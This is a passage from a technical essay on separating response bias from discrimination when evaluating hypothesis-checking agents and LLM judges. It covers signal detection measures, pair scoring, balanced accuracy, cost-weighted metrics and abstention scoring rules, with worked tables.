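The Crafting agents have a clearly higher k than the Pushblock agents but almost the same d′. Under the d′ model, the Pushblock agents lose accuracy because their threshold is too low. With the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint, they would get 90% of both true and false hypotheses right, and their k would be 0.80. Snodgrass and Corwin (1988) compared the two models on memory tests and warned that any index of performance assumes an underlying model, and that even acceptable models can lead to different conclusions.

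In *You Cannot "Count" How Many Items People Remember in Visual Working Memory*, a simple change in instructions raised an all-or-none measure of memory by roughly 30%, while d′ stayed the same. People's confidence reports also supported the view that their evidence was graded. If a checker's evidence is graded too, the all-or-none measure k will partly measure its default answer.

Signal detection theory doesn't remove the original ambiguity, because the formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If the evidence for false hypotheses were 2.6 times as spread out as the evidence for true ones, a threshold halfway between the centers would produce the Pushblock scores without any bias towards True. Unequal widths are plausible here because an episode with a true hypothesis usually ends with the named action opening the door, whereas one with a false hypothesis may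 end with another action opening it, with nothing happening, or without a proper test. Miyoshi calls the asymmetry between trials with and without a stimulus a defining feature of detection tasks.

Even with equal widths, a low criterion doesn't show that the agent is too willing to say True. Witt, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a change in perception can show up in the bias measure instead of in d′. A nurse whose thermometer reads one degree too high will report too many fevers, and c will be negative, although the nurse's rule for what counts as a fever is sound. Likewise, a predictor might systematically read ambiguous observations as favorable, and an evaluator who sees only the answers couldn't distinguish this from a low criterion.

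The measures can still show that models with nearly equal accuracy have opposite tendencies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* covers 44 open models and includes results from When2Call, which tests whether a model can decide when to call a tool and when to reply in some other way. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Together with their reported criteria (+0.76 and −0.64), those scores imply that Gemma called the tool in about 40% of the cases that warranted it and 10% of those that didn't, while Phi called it in about 86% and 58%. Gemma would do better by calling the tool more often, and Phi by calling it less often.

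### Taking the evidence away

The most direct way to find an agent's default is to ask it to judge hypotheses without any evidence. An agent that knows 73% of both kinds and defaults to True should answer True about 89% of the time, while one that guesses evenly but has trouble with false hypotheses should do so about half the time. Once g is measured separately, the scores determine s and r.

Marino and colleagues came close to running this test with their "no act" baseline, which had to answer from its first observation. They didn't report which answer it gave, and readers can't infer it from the accuracy, because every default scores 50% on a balanced set. A useful version of the test would show opening observations to the fully trained predictor and count how often it answers True.

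An agent could pass this test and still have Guess-True bias, because some undecided cases contain partial evidence. A well-calibrated predictor with no evidence outputs about 0.5 and may fall on either side of the cutoff, but with the stuck block it outputs about 0.75 and answers True every time. Evaluators should therefore also use episodes with some evidence but not enough to decide, and include matched true and false versions that look the same to the agent.

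For language models that compare two answers, an evaluator can remove the evidence by submitting the same answer twice. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, did this with judges that could also declare a tie. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B never preferred one copy over the other in 102 cases, under either neutral or strict instructions. On matched pairs in which one answer was better according to the dataset, the results were:

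| Judge | Neutral: chose the better answer | Strict: chose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87% | 79% |

A judge can therefore have a spotless record on identical inputs and still miss many real differences.

How an evaluator removes the evidence also matters. In a smaller experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B returned a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts, but picked a winner in all 80 cases where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the results would have given a false-preference rate of 67%, even though every false preference came from inputs that a working system might never pass to the judge. A hypothesis-checking agent could also behave oddly when given a blank evidence file, so a file of irrelevant but normal-looking evidence is safer.

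### Splitting episodes by what the agent did

An evaluator who has logs of the agent's actions can sort the episodes by whether the agent ran a decisive test, meaning one whose result depends on whether the hypothesis is true. This method doesn't require removing any evidence. In Pushblock, an episode includes a decisive test if the agent put the block in the named region and could see the door, or if the door opened while the block was elsewhere.

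If the agent answers True by default, its errors on false hypotheses should lie mainly in the undecided episodes, where it says True to nearly everything. If the predictor is poor at detecting that nothing happened, errors should also appear in the decided episodes, after the block has reached the named region and the door has stayed shut. A third possibility is that the agent runs decisive tests less often when the hypothesis is false, and guesses True and False equally often when it has no decisive result. False hypotheses would then be overrepresented among the undecided episodes, but only about half the answers there would be True.

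These explanations can hold at once, as they do with the stuck block, and a log would show each part separately.

Overall accuracy within each group would be misleading, because the truth of the hypothesis affects which group an episode ends up in. By the earlier calculation, three quarters of the undecided stuck-block episodes have a true hypothesis, so an agent that always answers True there is right 75% of the time. The evaluator should measure the rate of True answers separately for true and false hypotheses. If the sorting is right, the two rates should be about equal in the undecided group. If the agent answers True much more often when the hypothesis is true, it had evidence that the sorting did not account for.

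Marino and colleagues didn't publish such counts. They break down their results separately by the wording of the hypothesis, the objects it names, and whether it is true. The fixed Pushblock agents scored 88.1% on hypotheses that named the left region and 83.4% on those that named the right. The kind of count described here would be enough to tell whether this difference comes from how often the block got stuck.

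### Reversing the hypothesis

Another approach is to negate the hypothesis, so that the visible change refutes it. In Crafting, "a torch will be created" becomes "a torch will not be created". The negated hypothesis is false if the recipe works and the torch appears, and true if the recipe fails and nothing appears.

An agent that defaults to True should still do worse on false hypotheses after the change. An agent that has trouble noticing the absence of a torch should now do worse on true ones. With the Pushblock scores as an example, the predictions for true-case and false-case accuracy are:

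| Cause of the gap | "Will be created" | "Will not be created" |
|---|---|---|
| Default to True | 97% / 76% | 97% / 76% |
| Trouble noticing that nothing changed | 97% / 76% | 76% / 97% |

Marino and colleagues happened to include such a pair of sentences. The fixed Crafting agents scored 70.3% on the positive version and 77.7% on the negated one, and the finetuned agents scored 91.4% and 82.8%. These figures combine true and false hypotheses, so they can't be used to tell a default answer from a harder question. All four cells in the table above have the same average.

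Negation itself can be difficult for language models. Laubrock asked open models about statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the models' internal activations whether each statement was true. The probes were almost perfectly accurate in every model, but several models with only pretraining gave answers that did not track whether the statements were true. Lower accuracy on both true and false negated statements therefore suggests trouble with negation, while only a swap between the two scores suggests trouble with missing changes.

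Reversing the question instead of the hypothesis can help tell whether a model has a strict threshold or prefers a particular word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses this method with 1,880 questions about tools, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room. A fixed rule scores each question from −3 to +3 by how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, and the right answer is Yes only if the score is above zero. Every model therefore has the same known zero point, which a criterion calculated from two accuracies doesn't provide.

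The researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers and found the score at which it would say Yes half the time. Of the 21 models with reasoning off and a well-determined score, 18 had a positive one, meaning they leaned toward No. The median model said Yes to 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones. A model with exactly those rates would have a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about +0.6.

They then asked 16 of the models reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", to which "no" means that the tool is a good choice. A strict threshold makes a model reluctant to recommend the tool under both wordings. A preference for "no" makes it reluctant under the ordinary wording and eager under the reversed one. The average of the two criteria therefore gives the threshold, and half their difference gives the preference:

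| Model | Ordinary wording | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

Gemma-2-27b and GLM-4-32B look similar under the ordinary wording, but Gemma is biased against recommending tools, while GLM's bias is mostly toward the word "no". After the researchers removed the effect of word preference, all the models except GLM and the three Qwen3.5 models were still biased against recommending tools. The exact values should be treated with some caution because some of the 21 models never answered Yes half the time at any score. The criterion for those models is extrapolated, so the researchers rely only on its sign and rank.

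### Telling the agent how many hypotheses are true

If an agent guesses when it is unsure, a statement about the base rate should change its guesses but leave the cases it has settled alone. An agent told that nearly all hypotheses are false should guess False, and its true-case accuracy should then fall to s, the share of true hypotheses it can confirm. If it hears that nearly all are true, its false-case accuracy should fall to r. For Pushblock, the predictions for true-case and false-case accuracy are:

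| Explanation of the scores | Told nearly all are false | Told nearly all are true |
|---|---|---|
| Knows 73% of each kind, defaults to True | 73% / 100% | 100% / 73% |
| Settles 94% of true and 52% of false, guesses evenly | 94% / 100% | 100% / 52% |

Both kinds of agent respond to the statement, so reporting only that an agent "shifted towards False" doesn't tell them apart. To do that, an evaluator has to look at how far each score falls. The 2020 agents couldn't read such a statement, so an evaluator would have to move their predictor's cutoff instead.

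Laubrock used stated base rates to test whether signal detection theory describes language models. In his German authorship task, he told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI and compared their answers. He did this for 72 combinations of model version, text type and answer order. The criterion moved in 48 of them, always in the expected direction. It didn't move in the other 24 because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text, whatever the stated share.

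Discrimination (d′) was more stable than the criterion. It changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction, while the criterion changed by 1.19. The separation between the two measures isn't perfect, because the change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons. They separated more clearly in the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for both to change freely. In those, the criterion shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times.

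The test is less reliable when an agent overreacts to the stated prior. Raising that prior from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal observer would multiply its odds for every text by 16. Models with only pretraining multiplied theirs by between 1.2 and 4. After further training as assistants, five of the six models multiplied theirs by between about 39 and more than 50,000. An agent that overreacts this much will also reverse answers that its evidence had settled, which makes the test underestimate s and r. Stating less extreme priors, such as 40% and 60%, should reduce the problem.

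Changing a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, can move its threshold, but it can also change how well the model's confidence in its own answers separates the correct ones from the incorrect ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three small models over 168,000 trials. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved the threshold and improved the separation in all six combinations of model and dataset. The models hadn't learned anything, and one model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The higher temperature changed which answers the models gave and spread out their confidence values.

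Changing the temperature is therefore not a reliable way to tell a default answer from a harder question. It would fail in a different way with a one-word verdict, because a very high temperature makes True and False equally likely, which hides the effects of both the default and the evidence.

Telling a model to be bold or cautious doesn't reliably change its threshold alone, either. Cacioli found that a cautious prompt barely moved the threshold, made two of the models refuse in 8% to 11% of trials, and reduced discrimination. In Usami and colleagues' smaller experiment, strict instructions lowered Qwen2.5-32B's rate of false preferences between equally good answers from 25.8% to zero, but also lowered its rate of spotting a small difference in quality from 94% to 50%. Either a higher threshold or a poorer reading of the answers could explain both changes, and the researchers say they can't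 separate the two explanations with their data.

### Using the agent's confidence

A True or False answer shows only which side of the threshold the evidence fell on. If the agent also reports its confidence, an evaluator can work out what would have happened with other thresholds. Plotting the true-case accuracy against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. According to Yonelinas (1994), analysis of these curves is probably the strongest support for using signal detection theory in recognition memory.

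The curve can separate explanations that a single pair of scores can't. Suppose an evaluator makes the fixed Pushblock agents stricter until they call only 5% of false hypotheses True, down from 24%. The four explanations discussed so far fit the original scores equally well but predict different results:

| Explanation | True-case accuracy at 24% false alarms | True-case accuracy at 5% false alarms |
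|---|---|---|
| Knows 73% of each kind, defaults to True | 97% | 78% |
| Settles 94% of true and 52% of false, guesses evenly | 97% | 94% |
| Graded evidence, equal spread, low threshold | 97% | 82% |
| Graded evidence, false cases 2.6 times as spread out, threshold halfway | 97% | 27% |

The experiment would be easy to run. The predictor already outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the evaluator would only need to raise the cutoff above one half and score the same episodes again. The difference between 78% and 82% is small, but the shape of the whole curve would also help distinguish the two explanations. The know-or-guess model predicts a straight line over the range in which only the guesses change, while graded evidence would produce a curve.

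Plotting the z values instead of the raw shares tests the equal-width assumption. If the evidence is bell-shaped, the points form a straight line whose slope is the spread for false cases divided by the spread for true ones. Equal widths give a slope of 1, and the last row of the table would give 2.6. In Cacioli's experiments, the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, with reported values from 0.52 to 0.84. He compared a model's correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions, so the slopes don't apply to true and false hypotheses. But the widths were unequal in every condition, which is a good reason not to rely on a criterion calculated from one pair of scores.

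Confidence also helps with individual pairs of questions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* presents the same tool in two states with opposite right answers. A model that answers Yes both times may be ignoring the state, in which case it should be equally confident in both answers. If it uses the state but answers Yes too readily, it should be more confident in Yes when the tool would help. An evaluator could run the same test on a hypothesis-checking agent by pairing a world where a hypothesis is true with one where it is false.

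Two examples from the paper show that reasoning can affect similar-looking errors differently. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B answered Yes to using a hotplate for both very cold food and very hot food. With reasoning, it answered No for the hot food. Qwen3.5-27B answered No to using a rivet gun for both a loose joint and a jammed one, but with reasoning it answered Yes for the loose joint. The overall results follow the same pattern, with reasoning improving discrimination only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer and mainly making Yes answers more likely in several larger models.

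### When the agent has the evidence but doesn't use it

A model may also have evidence that its answers don't reflect, or even contradict, as in Laubrock's authorship experiments. Probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 2.66 for newspaper segments, but the d′ of the models' own answers was often near zero or negative. After assistant training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning it leaned towards "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts.

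A default shifts the answers to all texts in the same direction, so it can't produce a negative d′. Missing evidence would only bring d′ down to zero. The negative d′ means the models were treating properties of the texts as signs of the wrong author. When Laubrock added 16 labeled examples to the prompt, discrimination improved reliably in 8 of 11 conditions with chat messages.

A probe is therefore useful when an evaluator has access to a model's activations. If the probe separates true from false hypotheses much better than the model's answers do, after allowing for the threshold, the problem is how the model turns its evidence into an answer. But an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model understands the evidence. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better. If an agent gathers its own evidence, a probe on its final state can't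 show what a better test would have found.

### Changing only the default

If a default causes most of an agent's errors, removing it should fix most of them. The researchers behind *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tried this on four open models that were slow to say Yes. They first found a direction in each model's activations that made it more willing to say Yes, and pushed the activations that way. They then trained an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the altered one. Separately, they trained the same models on the correct answers. Accuracy on questions held back from training was:

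| Model | Before | After changing the default | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 59% | 61% | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 59% | 62% | 79% |

Changing the default moved the criterion in all four models but did not significantly change discrimination, and it raised accuracy by only a few points. Training on correct answers raised accuracy more. It also moved the criterion close to zero, but most of the gain must have come from better discrimination. These models clearly leaned towards "no", yet most of their errors came from failing to tell helpful actions from harmful ones.

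The correction also has to go in the right direction for the task. On other benchmarks, the same push towards acting raised balanced accuracy when a model was too reluctant to act, but usually lowered it or barely changed it when a model was already too ready to act.

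## How to report accuracy so that a default answer cannot flatter it

An evaluator often can't change an agent's default answer, but can choose a score that the default doesn't raise. Teachers faced the same problem with true-false tests, because pupils tend to mark a statement true when they don't know the answer.

### Right minus wrong on school tests

The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach studied this tendency, which he called acquiescence, in 1942. Messick, in the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, explains that it operates mainly when people lack knowledge or are unsure. It should therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak students on true items and widen it on false ones. For example, suppose one pupil knows 80% of the answers and another knows 40%:

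| | Knows 80% | Knows 40% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True items, both mark "true" when unsure | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| False items, both mark "true" when unsure | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Either kind, both toss a coin when unsure | 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Two pupils who answer "true" whenever they don't know will both get the true items right, so only their scores on the false items can show which of them knows more. For the same reason, false-case accuracy is a better measure of how much an agent with Guess-True bias knows than true-case accuracy is.

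*Manipulating Response Set in the True-False Test* (Knight, 1972) reports that Cronbach confirmed that true items were less reliable and valid than false ones, and that some students consistently acquiesced more than others. He also tried new test instructions, but they didn't remove the effect.

Knight retells Cronbach's example of a student who guesses on all ten items of a test and marks seven of them "true". If five items are true, the student gets between two and eight right, with an average of 5. If seven are true, the range is four to ten and the average is 5.8. A student who guesses "true" and "false" equally often averages 5 on both tests. Wright and Grosse (1985), in *Validity and Reliability of True-False Tests*, report that a preference for "true" can distort a score by as much as one standard deviation when the items a student doesn't know are unevenly split between true and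 false.

The usual correction for guessing is formula scoring, which subtracts W/(C − 1) from the number of right answers, where W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of choices per item (Frary, 1988, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*). With two choices, the score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. The original reasoning was that a student either knows an answer or guesses at random, so each wrong guess on a two-choice item implies one lucky guess to subtract.

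On a test with 50 true and 50 false items, a student who marks everything "true" scores 50 − 50 = 0, as intended. If 70 of the 100 items are true, the same student scores 70 − 30 = 40 without knowing anything. For an agent that knows a share k of the answers and guesses True with probability g when it doesn't, at base rate p, right minus wrong per item is

k + (1 − k)(2p − 1)(2g − 1)

The second term is the effect of the default. It disappears only if the test is balanced, the guesses are balanced, or the agent knows every answer.

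Frary points out that if nobody skips an item, right-minus-wrong scoring ranks people exactly as the number right does. The +1 and −1 reward in the 2020 simulated worlds was right-minus-wrong scoring, so it gave the same information as accuracy.

To correct for an unbalanced test, the evaluator can calculate right minus wrong answers as a share of the true items, do the same for the false items, and average the two. A student who always marks "true" scores +1 on the true items and −1 on the false ones, so the average is zero whatever the proportion of true to false items. If the student answers every item, this average equals Youden's J.

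### Comparing the measures

Two other common measures try to correct for chance. Cohen's kappa compares an agent's accuracy with the accuracy expected if it gave the same number of True answers without regard to the evidence:

kappa = (accuracy − chance accuracy)/(1 − chance accuracy)

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the agent's answers and the truth, with True coded as 1 and False as 0.

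The next table compares an agent that always answers True with one that checks each hypothesis and correctly classifies 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones.

| Measure | Always True, 90% true | Checker, 90% true | Checker, 50% true | Checker, 98% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 80% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
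| MCC | 0 by convention | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Unlike accuracy and F1, kappa and MCC give no credit to the agent that checks nothing, but they also vary with the share of hypotheses that are true. The checker's kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.18 as that share rises, although the checker performs equally well throughout. A reader comparing two papers with different shares could mistake the lower kappa for a worse agent.

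Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, compares common measures on five properties. Balanced accuracy, which he calls macro recall, has all five. Two of these properties are that the score doesn't change with the mix of true and false cases and that uninformed guessing always gets the same score. Kappa and MCC do change with the mix, and both can rise when a system makes an additional error. If an evaluator reweights the test set so that true and false cases count equally, accuracy equals balanced accuracy and kappa equals J.

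F1 has a further oddity, which Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, derives by rearranging its formula:

1 − F1 = number of errors/(number of true hypotheses + number of True answers)

If two agents make the same number of errors on the same test, the one that says True more often gets the higher F1. On 100 true and 100 false hypotheses, an agent whose only errors are accepting 40 false ones gets 0.83, while one whose only errors are rejecting 40 true ones gets 0.75.

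### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare language models by how often they misbehave. Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share x of its responses. The judge flags a share

(share of violations caught) × x + (false-flag rate) × (1 − x)

If two models differ in x by ten points, the shares that a judge flags differ by ten points times the judge's J, which is 6.1 points for a J of 0.61 and 4.9 points for a J of 0.49. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Collot and colleagues prefer to report balanced accuracy because its scale is more familiar.

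In their example, two judges label 1,000 responses. Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) all favor Judge B. The kappa and MCC values below are calculated from the counts in that example.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Clean responses wrongly flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
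| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| MCC | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The argument from J accounts for the size of the difference a judge shows, but not for the noise in its results. Judge A flags about 20% of responses and Judge B about 12%, so A's totals vary more from sample to sample. For two models that both break the rule about 8% of the time, this extra noise almost cancels A's advantage, so the judges would need nearly the same number of responses to detect a small difference, as their similar MCC values suggest. If the models broke the rule about 25% of the time, B would need roughly 19% more responses than A.

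Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Each judge ranked five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and the researchers used each measure to select a judge using a separate labeled set. The table shows how often the selected judge ranked the models best, and the average loss in ranking accuracy.

| Measure used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
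|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The paper's main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labeled examples, but its appendix gives 2,000 of each. The simulated judges were also unrealistic. Collot and colleagues drew both the share of violations caught and the false-flag rate at random from 0 to 100%, so about half the judges flagged clean responses more often than violations. The percentages probably don't carry over to a choice between two decent judges. The ordering is more believable, since balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss at every violation rate and sample size they tried.

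### When errors differ in cost

Balanced accuracy weights the true and false classes equally, which isn't always appropriate. Ferrer shows that this assumes errors matter more in proportion to the rarity of their class. In the example with 83 violations, missing one violation counts as much as wrongly flagging 11 clean responses.

Judge A catches 16 more violations than Judge B but wrongly flags 64 more clean responses. A is therefore the better choice if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false flag, and B is better if it is less than four times as bad.

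Collot and colleagues accept that some uses call for different priorities, and advise evaluators to look at the error rates for each class as well. They still want a single number for ranking, because a pair of accuracies doesn't settle which judge is better when each leads on one of them. Stating the costs and the base rate settles it. Expected accuracy is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by the base rate in use, p. Expected cost also takes account of how much each kind of error costs:

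expected cost = p × (cost of rejecting a true hypothesis) × (1 − true-case accuracy) + (1 − p) × (cost of accepting a false one) × false-alarm rate

The base rate here doesn't have to match the test set. Ferrer recommends using the rate expected in practice and leaving the test data as they are. She then divides the expected cost by that of the best constant answer, such as always True. A result above 1 means that the constant answer would be cheaper than the system. For the checker with 90% and 70% accuracy, with a cost of 1 for rejecting a true hypothesis, the results are:

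| Base rate in use | Cost of accepting a false hypothesis | Checker's cost | Cost of best constant answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 98% | 5 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.28 |

At a base rate of 90%, the checker is worth using if accepting a false hypothesis is at least 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a true one. A minimum ratio above 1 may mean only that the cutoff is wrong. If the checker outputs a probability, its developers can move the cutoff to suit how bad each error is.

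A paper that reports both accuracies lets readers do these calculations for their own circumstances. Opitz recommends reporting both when there are only a few classes, partly because they help predict how trustworthy an answer will be. If 90% of hypotheses were true, about 96% of this checker's True answers would be right, but if only 10% were true, that would fall to 25%.

Such forecasts assume that the agent's accuracy on each kind of hypothesis stays the same in use, which was only roughly true of the people who judged advertising claims in Serota's experiment. It may also be unclear from a measure's name which base rate or error costs it assumes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) sorts medical measures by how they treat error costs and by whether they use the test set's mix of cases, an equal mix or a stated one. Evaluators should state how they treat error costs and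 which mix they use, and give results for a range of base rates if they don't know the right one.

### When false hypotheses are rare

Suppose a test set has 980 true hypotheses and 20 false ones, and the agent rejects 12 of the false ones. Its false-case accuracy is 60%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78%, and testing another 10,000 true hypotheses wouldn't narrow it.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a share. If q is the observed share, n the number of cases and z = 1.96, its limits are

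[q + z²/(2n) ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval also works when an agent makes no errors. If the agent rejects all 20 false hypotheses, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. A simple interval of plus or minus two standard errors would have zero width, wrongly implying certainty.

| False hypotheses rejected | False-case accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
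| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 300 of 500 | 60% | 56% to 64% |

The best remedy is to collect more false hypotheses than would occur naturally. A set of 500 true and 500 false hypotheses gives precise estimates of the accuracy on each kind, and the formulas above convert these to any base rate. But the added hypotheses have to resemble the false ones the agent will be given in use. A hypothesis tested on shuffled data, as in Huang and colleagues' test of POPPER, can be easier to reject than a plausible claim that is wrong.

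Reweighting takes less work but adds no information. In the set with 20 false hypotheses, an evaluator can count each one 49 times so that true and false hypotheses have equal total weight, which makes the weighted accuracy equal to balanced accuracy. A single answer on a false hypothesis still changes the result by 2.5 points. If the evaluator instead copied each false hypothesis 49 times and treated the copies as separate cases, the interval would wrongly shrink to between 57% and 63%, although the agent has still faced only 20 different false hypotheses.

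### Giving every hypothesis a false twin

An evaluator can also pair each true hypothesis with a similar false one and give credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always answers True then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%. The worlds of 2020 would suit this method because the program already draws one true and one false hypothesis for each world. The evaluator could show the agent each hypothesis in a separate episode of the same world.

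Jenkins (2025), in *Do True-False Question Variants Create Bias?*, did something similar with 53 engineering students, although the aim was to prevent cheating. For each of 33 questions, some students received a true statement and others a false version. For example, one true statement described a simple horizontal curve as "a circular arc with a consistent radius", and the false version replaced "circular" with "elliptical". On average, students got 81.9% of the true versions right but only 59.3% of the false ones. The difference was statistically significant for 14 of the questions, and in all 14, students did better on the true version.

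Writing the false versions doesn't seem to have given the answers away. Students correctly judged 59.3% of the false statements that had a true version and 59.7% of those that didn't. If they knew the answers to the true and false versions equally often, the know-or-guess model implies that they knew the answer about 41% of the time and, when they didn't, guessed "true" 69% of the time.

No student answered both versions of a question, so Jenkins's results can't show what share of pairs a student would have got right on both versions. That share must be at least J and at most the lower of the two accuracies. It would be between 41% and 59% for these students, and between 73% and 76% for the fixed Pushblock agents.

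Scoring pairs also shows which answer the agent defaults to. True-case accuracy minus false-case accuracy equals the share of pairs in which the agent says True to both, minus the share in which it says False to both. An evaluator should report these two shares alongside the pair score.

The pair score still depends on how an agent guesses, as well as on what it knows. Suppose two agents each know both answers in 40% of the pairs and neither answer in the rest. If one answers True whenever it doesn't know, it gets 40% of the pairs right, while one that tosses a coin gets 55% on average, because it guesses both answers correctly in about a quarter of the remaining pairs.

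The agent also mustn't have access to the first twin when it judges the second. If it can use the fact that exactly one of the two is true, it only has to decide which is more plausible. Knight found that students' preference for "true" fell almost to zero when they chose between two alternatives instead of marking a statement true or false. That format helps remove a default, but it doesn't show whether an agent can judge a single statement.

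### Offering "undetermined" as an answer

Instead of forcing a guess in undecided cases, an evaluator can allow "undetermined", with a score of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "undetermined" and −L for a wrong one. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L), the threshold that *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses to judge models' decisions. For a hypothesis that is 75% likely to be true, like the one about the stuck block, the expected scores are:

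| Penalty (L) | Threshold for answering | Answer True | Answer False | Answer "undetermined" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | True |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | True or "undetermined" |
| 9 | 90% | −1.5 | −6.5 | 0 | "Undetermined" |

Right-minus-wrong scoring sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 1, so "undetermined" is never a better choice than guessing on a true-or-false question. L has to be larger than 1 to discourage guesses.

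Researchers write this rule in several ways, all of which favor the same decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, where τ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, a right answer scores +0.25 and a wrong one −0.75, the same ratio as L = 3. Kalai and colleagues give one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold.

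*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the threshold in the instructions of mainstream tests, so that developers can agree on what a test rewards even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Stating the rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the size of the penalty.

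Without the extra line, raising the threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

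These were small models. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Another study that Moon reviews found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Messick notes that when students may skip questions, bold students guess more than cautious ones, even when the penalty for wrong answers is severe, and usually benefit because they have partial knowledge. Cronbach therefore advised telling students to answer every item.

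Evaluators can also ask the agent for the probability that the hypothesis is true and apply the thresholds themselves, which lets them score the same answers at L = 1, 3 and 9. Moon tried this with the models' probabilities that their own answers were correct, after adjusting them using labeled examples. By design, a higher threshold could then never lead to more answers. But the adjustment didn't transfer well. When Moon fitted it on one set of questions and applied it to another, the result at a threshold of 75% was worse than simply offering "I abstain". Evaluators should therefore check the probabilities on the kind of hypotheses the agent will judge.

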